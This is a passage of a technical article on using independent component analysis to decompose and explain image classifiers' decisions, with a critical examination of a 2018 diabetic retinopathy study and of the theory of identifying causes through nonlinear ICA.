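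*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) treats the leftover as one more entry in the list, with its own contribution and heatmap. Its concepts are groups of directions rather than single directions, but their contributions are calculated in the same way. In the paper's explanation of why a network called one photograph a police van, five features, including windows, livery and blue lights, count in favour of the class. Only the leftover counts against it, so an explanation that omitted the leftover would have shown no reasons against the class.

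They also measure how much of a class's weight vector the kept directions cover, as one minus the ratio of the uncovered part's squared length to that of the whole vector. For the police van, they kept enough concepts to reach 0.5. In the two-cause example, the first PCA direction covers only 0.2 of the weight vector, even though it explains 90 per cent of the variance. However, coverage describes a class, not an individual image. When half of the weight vector is covered, the remainder may contribute almost nothing for one photograph and dominate for another, so each explanation should report the remainder alongside the components' contributions.

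### Rewriting the last layer or refitting it

The formula above rewrites the network's original last layer. The weights βₖ are calculated from a and D without any training, and the contributions and remainder add up to the network's score. In their 2018 study, De la Torre and colleagues instead trained a new linear classifier on the component scores. Its contributions add up exactly, without a remainder, to the new classifier's score, not the original network's.

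Such an explanation is faithful to the modified network. Whether it also explains the original depends on how closely the two networks agree on the image being explained, and they can disagree on it even if their overall performance is similar. Two classifiers that are each right on 80 per cent of images can disagree on up to 40 per cent if their errors fall on different images. In the two-cause example, a classifier refitted on s₁ + s₂ alone must give the images (1, −1) and (−1, 1) the same score, while the original gives them 4 and −4.

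If the modified network replaces the original in use, the problem disappears, because people then act on the decision being explained. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe a family of methods, post-hoc concept bottleneck models, that work this way by freezing the early layers, discarding the last one, and training a new one on concept scores. Rewriting is safer for auditing a network already in use. An analyst who refits should at least report both networks' scores for the image and check that they predict the same class.

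### Why this class and not its rival

A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so a component that adds the same amount to every class has no influence on the choice. To explain why class A beat class B, one subtracts the second formula from the first:

y_A − y_B = constant + (β_A1 − β_B1)c₁ + … + (β_An − β_Bn)cₙ.

We can add a rival class with the score f₁ + f₂ = 3s₁ + 3s₂ to the two-cause example. On the image (1, −1), the original class scores 4 and the rival scores 0. The original class's score minus the rival's is 2s₁ − 2s₂, so each cause contributes +2 to the difference. The second cause lowered the original class's score by 1 but lowered the rival's by 3, so it still helped the original class to win.

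The subtraction also removes any arbitrary quantity added to both scores. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same quantity to every class's score doesn't change any prediction. In the example, adding 2f₂ to both scores changes the winner's contributions on this image from +5 and −1 to +7 and −5, but the contributions to the difference are still +2 and +2.

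The explanation of a prediction depends on which rival class the predicted class is compared with. In their 2017 paper, de la Torre and colleagues report scores of −638.9, −379.7, −114.6, 62.8 and 167.1 for one photograph across the five grades of retinopathy, from no disease to the most severe. The score for the most severe grade is 806 points higher than the score for no disease and 104 points higher than the score for the grade just below it. The reasons for the larger gap explain why the network found disease at all. A doctor who already sees that the eye is diseased probably wants the reasons for the smaller gap, which explain why the network chose the most severe grade over the one below it.

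### Components at an earlier layer

A convolutional layer produces a grid of feature vectors for each image, one per position. ICA can treat each position as a separate sample, which makes samples plentiful. The vector at a position, with one number from each channel (feature map), takes the place of f, and the same unmixing matrix applies at every position. Chormai and colleagues, whose method chooses directions by relevance rather than independence, took 20 random positions from each of 500 images per class, which gave 10,000 vectors per class. Neighbouring vectors are computed from overlapping patches of the image, so 10,000 positions hold less information than 10,000 separate images would.

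Independence across positions also differs from independence across images. Wheels and windows rarely occupy the same position but tend to appear in the same photographs, so their scores may be negatively related across positions and positively related across images. Averaging over positions may also make a pattern that stands out at single positions harder for ICA to find, because sums of many values tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

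If only averaging and the linear layer follow, the split remains exact at every position. Vielhaben and colleagues compute each concept's contribution at each position, and the average over the grid is that concept's contribution to the class score. This gives one heatmap per concept, and the heatmaps add up to the ordinary class activation map.

Further back, the remaining layers set negative values to zero and pick maxima, and the class score is no longer a sum over components. Suppose the rest of the network computes max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1), and an image has c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2. The output is 2, compared with 0 when both scores are zero. Common attribution methods divide those 2 points differently:

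| Method | First component | Second component | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

Occlusion removes one component at a time, and the separate losses add up to more than the components' joint effect. Integrated Gradients raises both scores together from zero, and the output does not change until their sum passes 1. The Shapley value averages a component's effect over every order of adding the components. The first component adds nothing if it is added before the second, and 1 if it is added after. All three methods are valid, but they use different conventions for dividing a joint effect, so at an earlier layer the explanation depends on the convention as well as on the network.

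Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network near the image by a linear function, which restores the simple formula but makes the result inexact. Fel and colleagues found that estimates of importance are more faithful towards the end of the network, but earlier layers give more precise locations. The retinopathy network has only 16 positions left before its final averaging, and each receives input from a patch of at least 637 by 637 pixels of a 640 by 640 photograph, so a heatmap drawn directly from that layer could hardly show where a lesion is.

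### Tracing a component to pixels

Even if ICA operates at the last layer, then, showing where a component's score arose means going back through the earlier ones. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does this one layer at a time. It starts with the quantity to be explained and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each added. If neuron k holds the relevance Rₖ, and neuron j has the value hⱼ and feeds into k with the weight wⱼₖ, then j receives

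Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × hⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ hᵢwᵢₖ.

If a neuron's two inputs contributed 6 and −2, the neuron passes 150 per cent of its relevance to the first and −50 per cent to the second. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if the layers have no constant (bias) terms. If they do, the basic rule includes the bias in the denominator, and the bias's share of the relevance does not reach the inputs.

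The rule becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel. With inputs of 100 and −99, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes on 100 and −99, and such large values can dominate the map. One variant adds a small amount to the denominator. Another, LRP-γ, gives positive weights extra influence. If it counts them double, the inputs become 200 and −99 and receive 1.98 and −0.98. The map has less extreme values and the total relevance is still preserved, but the analyst has chosen to give less weight to negative evidence. De la Torre and colleagues noted in 2017 that requiring the total to stay the same does not determine a unique way of dividing it.

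Their alternative is the receptive-field score map, where a neuron's receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence it. The method starts by splitting the score at each layer into a part that depends on the layer's input and a part that comes from the layer's own constants. It sends only the first part back. For example, a layer that computes 1 + 2h outputs 5 when h = 2. If each unit of output is worth 2 points of class score, the output is worth 10 points, of which 8 go back to the input and 2 stay with the layer. At the end, the pixels' scores and the points kept at all the layers add up to the class score.

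This divides the score uniquely, with no γ to choose. In a network whose only other nonlinear steps are zeroing negative values and taking maxima, each pixel's share equals its value times the derivative of the class score with respect to it. A pixel with value zero therefore receives nothing, however much the decision would change if it were brighter. The paper's rule for average pooling is also questionable. It divides a score equally among positions, so a position where a feature is absent gets as much as one where it is strong, whereas the class activation map gives each position the amount it contributed.

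The retained constants belong to receptive fields, not single pixels. To draw them, de la Torre and colleagues spread each one over its receptive field as a two-dimensional Gaussian, because pixels near the centre of the field influence a neuron more than those at the edge. A hidden layer with 20 by 20 positions becomes 400 overlapping Gaussians, each 189 pixels wide in their example. The same procedure can draw the scores of any hidden layer, so the backward pass can stop early if a blurrier map is acceptable. For some of the retinopathy components, they stopped where the receptive field was 61 by 61 pixels, just under 1 per cent of the photograph. The sum over the map is exact, but the position of a score within its receptive field comes from the assumed Gaussian, not the image.

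### From score to component to pixel

Chormai and colleagues combine the two divisions into one procedure. The first step attributes the class score to the components, giving each a contribution Rₖ. At the last hidden layer this is simply βₖcₖ. The second step treats Rₖ as the output to be explained and attributes it to the pixels, giving a value Rₚₖ for every pair of pixel p and component k. If both steps preserve totals, then

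Σₚ Rₚₖ = Rₖ and Σₖ Rₖ = y,

apart from any constants. Under some further conditions a stronger rule holds: at each pixel, the values for all components add up to that pixel's value in the ordinary heatmap. Suppose the image with contributions +5 and −1 consists of three patches:

| Patch | First component | Second component | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Middle | +1 | −3 | −2 |
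| Lower | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Total | +5 | −1 | +4 |

The ordinary heatmap marks the lower patch as evidence for the class, but it cannot show that this evidence belongs to a component that counted against the class overall.

Chormai and colleagues insert a virtual layer into the network that converts the features into component scores and back again. The output does not change, because the second conversion undoes the first. LRP then runs backwards as usual, except that only one component's relevance passes through the virtual layer. Because their directions are orthogonal, they can convert the scores back with the transpose of the same matrix. ICA's directions are generally not orthogonal, so W must be paired with D. If the analyst dropped components, the part of the features that the remaining ones don't capture has to pass through as an extra component.

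LRP satisfies the stronger rule under those conditions. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy only the weaker one, because the second step would require nested integrals for Integrated Gradients and nested sums over all subsets for the Shapley value. Chormai and colleagues replace the inner calculation with a linear approximation of Rₖ. The component maps still add up to the same grand total, but they no longer add up to the ordinary heatmap at each pixel.

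Centring also produces contributions that a component map cannot locate. In a photograph without the lesion, the lesion component contributed −2 relative to the average. Those 2 points come from the subtracted average rather than from anything in the photograph, so the map has no region to colour. A contribution from something absent has to appear as a number beside the map.

### Independence belongs to the data set

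The word "independent" in the method's name describes how component scores vary over many images. A single image has one fixed value for each component, so independence does not apply to it, and the contributions +5 and −1 are not two separate reasons for the prediction. If the classifier in the example accepted the class only when y exceeded 5, it would reject this image and accept only (1, 1). Both causes would have to be favourable, even though they are independent across the data.

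Because the causes are independent, the variance of the class score across images can be divided between them. The total is 26, of which the first cause contributes 25 and the second 1. The variance can't be divided between the features in this way because they are correlated. The variances of 3f₁ and −f₂ are 45 and 5, and a covariance term of −24 brings the total to 26. The first cause's 96 per cent share applies to the variance over the whole collection, and its share of a single image's score can be different. On the image with a score of 4, it contributes 125 per cent of the total.

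Components that are independent over the whole data set can also be dependent among the images that received the same prediction. Suppose a classifier selects every image on which at least one of the two causes is +1. Three of the four combinations of values remain, and among these images, if one cause is −1, the other must be +1, so the two causes have a correlation of −0.5. Running ICA on one predicted class may therefore return different components from running it on all the images.

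## The diabetic retinopathy study

De la Torre and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in September 2018. Three of the four authors were computer scientists in Tarragona, and the fourth, Pedro Romero-Aroca, was an ophthalmologist at the university hospital in Reus. The first author, De la Torre Gallart, also described the study in a doctoral thesis that year, *Diabetic Retinopathy Classification and Interpretation Using Deep Learning Techniques*, which adds some details to the preprint and gives a few numbers that conflict with it.

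Doctors grade diabetic retinopathy on a standard five-grade scale, based on the types and number of lesions in the retina. The earliest lesions are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the small blood vessels. De la Torre and colleagues argued that a network that grades as well as a doctor must hold the same information about lesions. Because the network's last layer is linear, they expected this information to be already disentangled in the features, where ICA could separate it.

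| Grade | What a doctor finds | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No abnormality | 55,796 | 2,150 | 7,363 |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only | 5,259 | 209 | 731 |
| 2, moderate | Microaneurysms or bleeding, short of the criteria for grade 3 | 11,192 | 490 | 1,461 |
| 3, severe | At least 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or beaded veins in two quarters, or prominent abnormal small vessels in one | 1,805 | 61 | 220 |
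| 4, proliferative | Fragile new vessels, or bleeding in front of the retina | 1,598 | 90 | 225 |
| Total | | 75,650 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The photographs come from EyePACS, a collection released for a public competition on the website Kaggle. They show both eyes of each patient and were taken with different cameras and in different lighting. Ophthalmologists had graded every photograph, and the network learned from these grades alone, without any marking of where the lesions were.

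The network has 17 layers and 391,325 adjustable parameters, about a sixtieth as many as a leading retinopathy classifier of the time. Each of seven blocks of two convolutional layers shrinks the image, then another convolution and an averaging step produce the 64 features. The last layer has 320 weights and five constants. Grades 3 and 4 make up only 4.5 per cent of the training photographs, so the training procedure balanced the grades by adding rotated, mirrored and brightened copies.

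### Quadratic weighted kappa

With such uneven grades, accuracy is a poor measure of performance. A classifier that gave every validation photograph grade 0 would be right 72 per cent of the time. Accuracy also treats all mistakes alike, although mistaking grade 4 for grade 0 is much worse than mistaking it for grade 3. The study therefore uses quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two sets of grades:

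κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²/16.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of photographs to which the doctor gave grade i and the network grade j. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated but each grade kept its frequency in both. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a mistake of two grades count four times as much as a mistake of one, and a mistake of four grades 16 times as much. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The classifier that always answers "grade 0" gets 0. De la Torre Gallart puts the agreement between expert ophthalmologists at about 0.80.

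The factor of 16 cancels, so kappa compares the average squared mistake with the average that random pairing would produce. If the network assigns each grade about as often as the doctors do, random pairing gives an average squared mistake of 2.1 on the validation photographs. A kappa of 0.80 then corresponds to an average squared mistake of 0.42.

The network was also trained to maximise kappa. Training therefore rewarded it for ordering photographs correctly by severity, but not directly for telling one type of lesion from another.

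### From 64 features to three components

De la Torre and colleagues ran ICA on the training images several times, with a different number of components each time. For each number, they trained a new linear classifier on the component scores and measured its kappa on the 3,000 validation photographs.

De la Torre and colleagues settled on three components. The new classifier reached a kappa of 0.790, compared with 0.800 for the original network, and its last layer needs only 15 weights and five constants. They also plotted both sets of numbers with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The two plots looked much alike. Grades 0, 2 and 4 formed separate regions, grade 1 was mixed with grade 0, and grades 3 and 4 partly overlapped. They concluded that ICA had extracted everything important for the classification.

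The loss of 0.010 is small, but its size is uncertain. On 3,000 photographs it corresponds to about 63 units of squared error, which could come from 63 previously correct photographs that are now wrong by one grade, or from just four healthy eyes now placed in grade 4. For an earlier network, De la Torre Gallart reports a kappa of 0.740 on 53,576 photographs, with a 95 per cent margin of 0.006. With 3,000 photographs the margin would be about four times as wide, or 0.025. The margin for the difference between two classifiers is narrower, because they see the same photographs and make many of the same mistakes, but the preprint does not report it.

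The starting figure is also in some doubt. An earlier chapter of the thesis reports a validation kappa of 0.814 for the network. The chapter on ICA refers back to that network and division of the data, but gives 0.800. If 0.814 is the right baseline, the loss with three components is 0.024.

The validation photographs served both to choose the number of components and to score the result. Picking the best of several options on a set of images slightly inflates its score on those images. The effect is probably minor with only a few options. The preprint lists a test set of 10,000 photographs that could have provided an unbiased estimate, but it gives no test score for either classifier. According to the thesis, the original network's kappa fell from 0.814 on the validation set to 0.801 on the test set, a larger drop than the 0.010 that the preprint attributes to compression.

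It is also hard to tell how De la Torre and colleagues chose three components. They describe three as the smallest number that achieves maximum performance. But a linear classifier using all 64 components could match the original network's 0.800, so they must have accepted some shortfall, and they do not say how much. They give no scores for two or four components either, so a reader cannot tell whether performance clearly levelled off at three.

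### Why kappa cannot test independence

Even a perfectly measured kappa would not show that ICA had found the right three components. Write c for the three component scores of an image, and let the refitted classifier compute the class scores as b + Bc, where B has one row of weights per class. Now replace the components with any mixture of them, c′ = Rc, where R is an invertible matrix. Since c = R⁻¹c′, the class scores are

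b + Bc = b + (BR⁻¹)c′.

A linear classifier with the weights BR⁻¹ therefore gives every image the same scores as before, and so the same grade. The best achievable kappa is the same for the components and for any invertible mixture of them, because it depends only on the three-dimensional space they span.

The explanation, however, depends on the axes. For example, suppose two components have weights of 4 and 2 for some class, and an image has scores of 2 and −1 on them. The contributions are +8 and −2, and the class score is 6. Replacing the components with their sum and difference changes the image's scores to 1 and 3 and the weights to 3 and 1, so both contributions are +3. The class score is still 6, and no other image's class score changes either, but the explanation now has two equal reasons for the class instead of one for it and one against it.

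A training procedure that penalises large weights could favour some mixtures over others, because rescaling a component changes the size of its weight. But a penalty on squared weights would not favour ICA or whitened PCA over the other, because the two differ only by a rotation, which leaves the length of each class's weight vector unchanged. Several studies had compared PCA and ICA for object recognition, with seemingly contradictory results. Vicente, Hoyer and Hyvärinen (2007) argued in *Equivalence of Some Common Linear Feature Extraction Techniques* that whitened PCA may give results identical to ICA's in some cases. One reason is that a rotation preserves the distances between images, so a classifier that compares distances gives the same results with either method.

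Depending on the software, ICA may not even have influenced the choice of the three-dimensional space. In scikit-learn, a widely used program library, FastICA first projects the data onto as many principal components as the user requests independent components. If de la Torre and colleagues used this or a similar program, their three components span the same space as the first three principal components, which would also have scored 0.790. Their search for the number of components would then have been a search for the number of principal components. They do not name their software, but for the optimisation they cite Hyvärinen's 1999 paper on fast fixed-point algorithms, the family that includes FastICA.

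They may instead have whitened more than three directions and looked for the three most non-Gaussian ones among them. In that case ICA would have determined the space, and the kappa of 0.790 would show that this space is useful. The kappa would still not be evidence about the axes.

One could also test the axes by measuring how dependent the three component scores are on one another, checking whether repeated runs return the same three directions, or comparing the components with something known about the images. De la Torre and colleagues report only the last of these, a comparison with lesions, so their case for the components depends on it.

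### The maps

To make the comparison, they drew a separate map for each component by tracing its score back to the photograph. They say positive scores on all three components count towards grade 0 and negative scores signal disease, so they kept only the negative points beyond two standard deviations. They show three coarse maps each for a grade 2 and a grade 4 photograph, and one map in full pixel detail for a grade 3 photograph.

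The study comes closest to explaining a single decision in the caption to the detailed map. The class scores for grades 0 to 4 are −661.0, −294.1, −10.3, 70.3 and 26.3, so the network chose grade 3, 44 points ahead of grade 4. The component scores are 0.0174, −0.0181 and −0.0237. By the rule about signs, the first component counted towards a healthy eye and the other two towards disease.

These numbers do not explain the decision, because the weights that connect them are missing. A separate plot shows how much each component contributes to each class, but its scale runs from about −0.5 to 1, while the class scores are in the hundreds. Readers therefore cannot work out how many of the 44 points came from each component.

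The component scores are also puzzling. If each component had a variance of one, as is usual, all three scores would be almost exactly average, which would be strange for an eye with severe disease. The components may have been scaled differently, since the documentation of scikit-learn's *fastica function* shows that an older default setting left the variance arbitrary. Without knowing the scale, a reader cannot tell from the scores whether this eye was unusual.

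### The match with lesions

De la Torre and colleagues report that the maps of component 2 have "an almost perfect match with real lesions", with very few false positives and false negatives. The other two components, 0 and 1, include regularities not directly related to relevant lesions. They conclude that ICA acts as a filter that separates lesions from blink artefacts, noise and other patterns in the photographs.

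If component 2 follows lesions this closely, the result is notable for a method that uses no lesion markings. But the claim comes without numbers. To measure the rates of false positives and false negatives, someone must mark the lesions in a set of photographs, then count the lesions the map finds, the lesions it misses and the highlighted areas that contain no lesion. The preprint mentions only that clinicians helped to interpret the components, and the thesis adds that an ophthalmologist validated the maps. Neither reports the number of photographs or lesions, or whether the ophthalmologist knew which map came from which component.

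The study also doesn't compare its component maps with the ordinary heatmap of a class score, drawn without ICA, which may match the lesions just as well. De la Torre Gallart reports a high correlation between such heatmaps and real lesions for this same kind of network, again without a count. If a network grades eyes by their lesions, maps of many directions in its feature space will probably highlight lesions, so a match with one component does not show that ICA's directions are better than others. The match is also weaker evidence because the researchers had three components to choose from and identified the lesion component after looking at the maps.

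A fair test would mix the maps of the ICA components with maps of the class score, the first three principal components and a few random rotations of those three. An ophthalmologist who did not know where each map came from would then mark its matches and misses. If component 2 did clearly better than the principal components and the random rotations, that would be evidence for ICA that kappa cannot provide.

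For the thesis, De la Torre Gallart applied the network to about 19,000 photographs from patients at the hospital in Reus. These photographs could also have been used to check whether component 2 still followed the lesions in a new population, but the thesis does not use the components here. It adapts the network to the hospital's grading scale by refitting the last layer on all 64 features.

### Three signs of disease, or one?

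The preprint's conclusion is broader than its results. It describes the method as a way to identify and locate "the mathematically independent signs of the disease", with three maps for every image, and an earlier passage refers to three possible independent causes of the diagnosis. But the authors themselves interpret two of the three components as including patterns unrelated to relevant lesions, and a blink artefact is not a sign of retinopathy. On that reading, the study found only one component that follows lesions.

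"Mathematically independent" could mean only that an algorithm searched for independence. The study does not test this weaker claim either, because it reports no measure of how independent the component scores were. The thesis drops "mathematically" and calls the components the independent signs of the disease.

The results also count against the original hypothesis that the features represent types of lesion separably, as a doctor distinguishes microaneurysms from bleeding or new vessels. If they did, different components would probably follow different types, but component 2 apparently follows lesions in general. The network may have merged the types because they all raise the grade, or three components may have been too few to separate them.

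If the two remaining components contain only artefacts and noise, it is hard to see why negative scores on them should signal disease. Either the classifier partly relies on artefacts when it grades an eye, which its users would want to know, or these components carry information about the disease that the maps do not show. Refitting the classifier on component 2 alone would help to decide between these explanations. If kappa stayed near 0.790, the other two components would be unnecessary, and if it fell, they would carry information about the grade. The search over numbers of components does not answer this, because ICA with a single component may return a direction other than component 2.

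De la Torre Gallart found that the network's scores were robust to changes in rotation, lightness and saturation but very sensitive to hue, and suggests that the network uses colour to tell lesions from healthy tissue. Since the photographs came from different cameras, a component could partly reflect which camera was used. Shifting the hue of a photograph and recording which component scores change would show which components could be affected in this way.

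### What the study establishes about redundancy

The best-supported result is that three weighted sums of the 64 features grade the validation photographs almost as well as all 64 features do. This result doesn't depend on the components being independent or matching lesions, and uncertainty about the exact loss in performance affects it little.

The step from 64 to three is nevertheless less surprising given that a network with five classes and a linear last layer uses at most four directions to choose a class. The differences between the score for grade 0 and each of the other four scores determine every probability and predicted grade, and each difference is a fixed weighted sum of the features. Four numbers therefore reproduce all of the original network's decisions exactly, without retraining, and would do so even if the features had no redundancy.

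Because the grades are ordered, a single number could in principle be enough to separate all five. Suppose that t measures severity and that the score for grade k is kt − k²/2. The grade nearest to t then has the highest score, so the predicted grade rises from 0 to 4 as t increases.

ICA found these useful directions without using the grades or the weights of the last layer, and it could easily have missed them. In this network, the directions that stand out statistically are also the ones that carry the information about the grade. This helps someone who wants a short summary of the features, whichever axes they choose inside the three-dimensional space.

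The features' redundancy, as measured by variance, is less clear. The chapter on ICA repeats the preprint's figure of ten principal components for 99 per cent of the variance, but the earlier chapter on the same network reports about 32 for 98.3 per cent and 48 for 99.997 per cent. Rescaling the features before PCA, or using a differently trained copy of the network, could produce this discrepancy, but De la Torre Gallart does not explain it.

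The same chapter describes networks trained with between 32 and 512 features. Those with 32 performed worse than those with 64, and using more than 64 did not improve performance further. So although three numbers can summarise the features of the finished network, a network trained with only three features might not have learned to grade as well.

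## When a trained classifier holds its causes in linear form

To treat ICA's components as causes, De la Torre and colleagues had to assume that the network had already mostly separated the causes, because causes rarely combine in an image by simple addition. Dimmer lighting, for instance, multiplies the brightness of every pixel, so its effect on a pixel depends on whether a lesion is there.

Let G be the unknown process, including anatomy, disease and camera, that turns the causes s into an image x. Let φ be the part of the network that turns the image into features, so that f = φ(x) = φ(G(s)). The ICA model holds if φ undoes everything nonlinear in G, which leaves

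φ(G(s)) = Ds,

with the same matrix D for every image. If there are as many features as causes, D must be invertible. If there are more features than causes, the columns of D must be linearly independent, so that for each cause some weighted sum of the features equals it. Leemann and colleagues call such a feature extractor faithful if it also ignores changes in the image that no cause can produce. They add that the equation may hold only in one region of the feature space, which is enough if the analyst applies the method only there.

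A network can keep every cause and still fail this condition. Suppose f₁ = s₁ and f₂ = s₂ + s₁². Both causes are recoverable, since s₂ = f₂ − f₁², but no weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ equals s₂. ICA computes only weighted sums, so it cannot return s₂.

Comon's theorem also requires that the causes be independent and that at most one of them be Gaussian. Linear form depends on the network and on how images arise, while independence depends on which images are in the collection. If a clinic photographs only patients with advanced disease, two causes may become dependent even though the network is unchanged.

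### What a linear last layer guarantees

The 2018 study argued that a network that grades as well as a doctor must hold the same information about lesions, and must hold it in linear form because its last layer is linear. The second step confuses the class with its causes. A linear last layer makes the class score a weighted sum of the features in every network, well trained or not. It does not make each cause a weighted sum of them. Suppose the class depends only on s₁ + s₂, and the network has the features

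f₁ = s₁ + s₂ and f₂ = (s₁ − s₂)³.

The last layer can classify as accurately as possible using only f₁. Together, f₁ and f₂ keep all the information about the causes s₁ and s₂. For example, s₁ is half the sum of f₁ and the cube root of f₂. But no weighted sum of f₁ and f₂ gives s₁ or s₂.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the general reason. The training loss depends only on the final predictions, so two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, even if one has discarded a variable that the other retains. In experiments in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026), a classifier trained on the features of a narrow hidden layer did no better than chance at predicting a variable that the labels did not require. Widening the layer raised that classifier's accuracy by 11 percentage points. Whether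 a network keeps information it does not need to predict the classes can therefore depend on its architecture.

For retinopathy, the linear last layer is even evidence against linear form. An eye can reach grade 3 with, for example, 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina or beaded veins in two quarters. One eye might only just meet the first criterion and have no beaded veins, while another only just meets the second and has no haemorrhages. An eye halfway between them would have 10 haemorrhages in each quarter and beaded veins in one, so it would meet neither criterion and be grade 2.

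If the features held these amounts in linear form, every class score would be a weighted sum of the amounts plus a constant. The halfway eye's score for each grade would then be the average of the other two eyes' scores. Grade 3 has the highest score for both of those eyes, so the halfway eye would wrongly be graded 3 as well. A network that grades all three correctly must compute something nonlinear from the lesion amounts before its last layer. Its features might instead hold yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the eye meets each criterion, because a weighted sum of these can represent "or". ICA would then at best recover the criteria rather than the amounts of each lesion.

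### Why independence alone has no unique answer

Without the requirement of linear form, a search for independent components has no unique answer, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) summarise the result in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*: for any two variables x₁ and x₂, there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. One such function is the percentile of x₂ among all images with the same x₁. These percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the value of x₁, so they are independent of it. If independence were the only requirement, any measured variable, even the brightness of a single pixel, could count as an independent cause.

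The true causes themselves can be replaced by a different independent set. Suppose two independent causes are each spread evenly between 0 and 1.

1. Convert each cause to the value at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian.
2. Rotate the pair of Gaussian values by 45 degrees, which leaves them independent.
3. Convert each rotated value back to its percentile, as a number between 0 and 1.

An image with causes (0.84, 0.50) has the Gaussian values (1, 0). These become (0.71, 0.71) after the rotation and (0.76, 0.76) after the last step. Over all images, the two new values are independent and evenly spread, just like the original causes, but each depends on both causes. Reversing the steps recovers the old pair from the new one, so some process G′ produces exactly the same images from the new pair. Rotating by other angles gives other solutions. Non-Gaussianity does not help to choose among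 them, because a nonlinear conversion can give a variable any distribution. Leemann and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that networks likewise cannot learn to separate causes without labels unless additional assumptions are made.

Linear ICA avoids the problem by assuming f = Ds, which rules out the conversions in the first and third steps. The component scores cannot confirm this assumption. If a network's features were a linear mixture of the new pair, ICA would return that pair. The components would pass checks of independence and of stability across runs, but they would still be blends of the true causes.

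### Time segments as labels

The causes can be recovered if their distribution changes in a known way with something outside the images. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, used time as this outside variable. They cut a recording into segments and trained an ordinary network to identify which segment each data point came from. Then they discarded the output layer and ran linear ICA on the last hidden layer.

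Their model assumes that the causes are independent and that each one's distribution changes from segment to segment. For cause i in segment t,

log p(sᵢ) = λᵢ(t) q(sᵢ) − constant,

where q is a fixed function and λᵢ(t) varies with the segment. With q(s) = −s²/2, for example, the cause is Gaussian and λ is one over its variance, so the cause is strong in some segments and weak in others.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predicted probabilities of the segments equal the true ones. The difference between the scores of segments t and 1 then equals the logarithm of the ratio of the data's densities in those segments, apart from a constant. Each density contains an unknown factor that describes how G stretches space, but G is the same in every segment, so the factor cancels. What remains is

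(wₜ − w₁)·f = Σᵢ (λᵢ(t) − λᵢ(1)) q(sᵢ) + constant,

where wₜ holds the last layer's weights for segment t. Every segment after the first adds one equation. With n causes, n features and at least n + 1 segments in which the λs vary in sufficiently different ways, the equations imply that the quantities q(sᵢ) are a linear mixture of the features, plus a constant. They are also independent and non-Gaussian, even if the causes themselves are Gaussian within each segment, so linear ICA can separate them.

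The method therefore recovers each cause up to a pointwise transformation. If q is the square function, causes of +2 and −2 give the same result. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the sign can be recovered in principle, but say that the procedure may be very hard to carry out.

Hyvärinen and Morioka tested the method on 20 artificial causes mixed by random networks. It recovered them reasonably well, while the other methods failed once the mixing was nonlinear. Recovery improved with more segments and got harder with deeper mixing networks. They also trained on magnetic recordings of nine people's brains at rest. Using the resulting features, they could identify what the same people were later seeing, hearing or feeling with higher accuracy than with features from the other methods. But they note that whitening alone would have given the same accuracy as ICA, so this result is not evidence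 that ICA found the right axes.

Hyvärinen and colleagues extended the theory to other labels, including classes. If the classes affect each cause in the simple way described above, n + 1 classes are enough to recover the causes, but linear ICA is still needed as a final step. If they affect the causes in a more complex way, 2n + 1 classes are enough without that step, but the network must learn a different task, distinguishing real image-label pairs from pairs with shuffled labels.

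In both cases, the causes need only be independent within each class. They may be dependent across the whole collection, for example if severe disease increases several types of lesion at once. This makes the theory more general than ICA, but linear ICA on the pooled images may fail when the causes are dependent. Hyvärinen and colleagues also warn that a label computed from the image can break independence within classes. A retinopathy grade is close to such a label. A grade 3 eye with too few haemorrhages to meet that criterion must meet another, so the lesion types are dependent within the grade.

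### Ordinary classification

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) proved a result for standard classifiers. In their model of the data, all classes are equally likely, and each class c has a unit vector v_c in d dimensions. The vector of causes s is also a unit vector, so it lies on a sphere. Its density in class c is proportional to exp(κ v_c·s). This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a round Gaussian on the sphere's surface, and a larger κ makes it narrower. A continuous process G turns the causes into an image, and different causes always give different images.

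The theorem concerns a network with d features and a linear last layer that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In such a network, the features are an invertible linear function of the causes. The proof resembles the one for time segments. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, so for any two classes

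(w_c − w_c′)·f = κ(v_c − v_c′)·s.

Fixing all d directions takes at least d + 1 classes, whose vectors must not all lie in one flat slice of the space.

The 2018 argument lacks two conditions that this proof relies on. The theorem requires the exact size of every difference between scores, whereas high accuracy means only that the correct class usually has the highest score. It also requires these differences to depend on the causes in enough directions. In the example with the cubed feature, the class depended only on s₁ + s₂, so the network could distort s₁ − s₂ without raising the loss.

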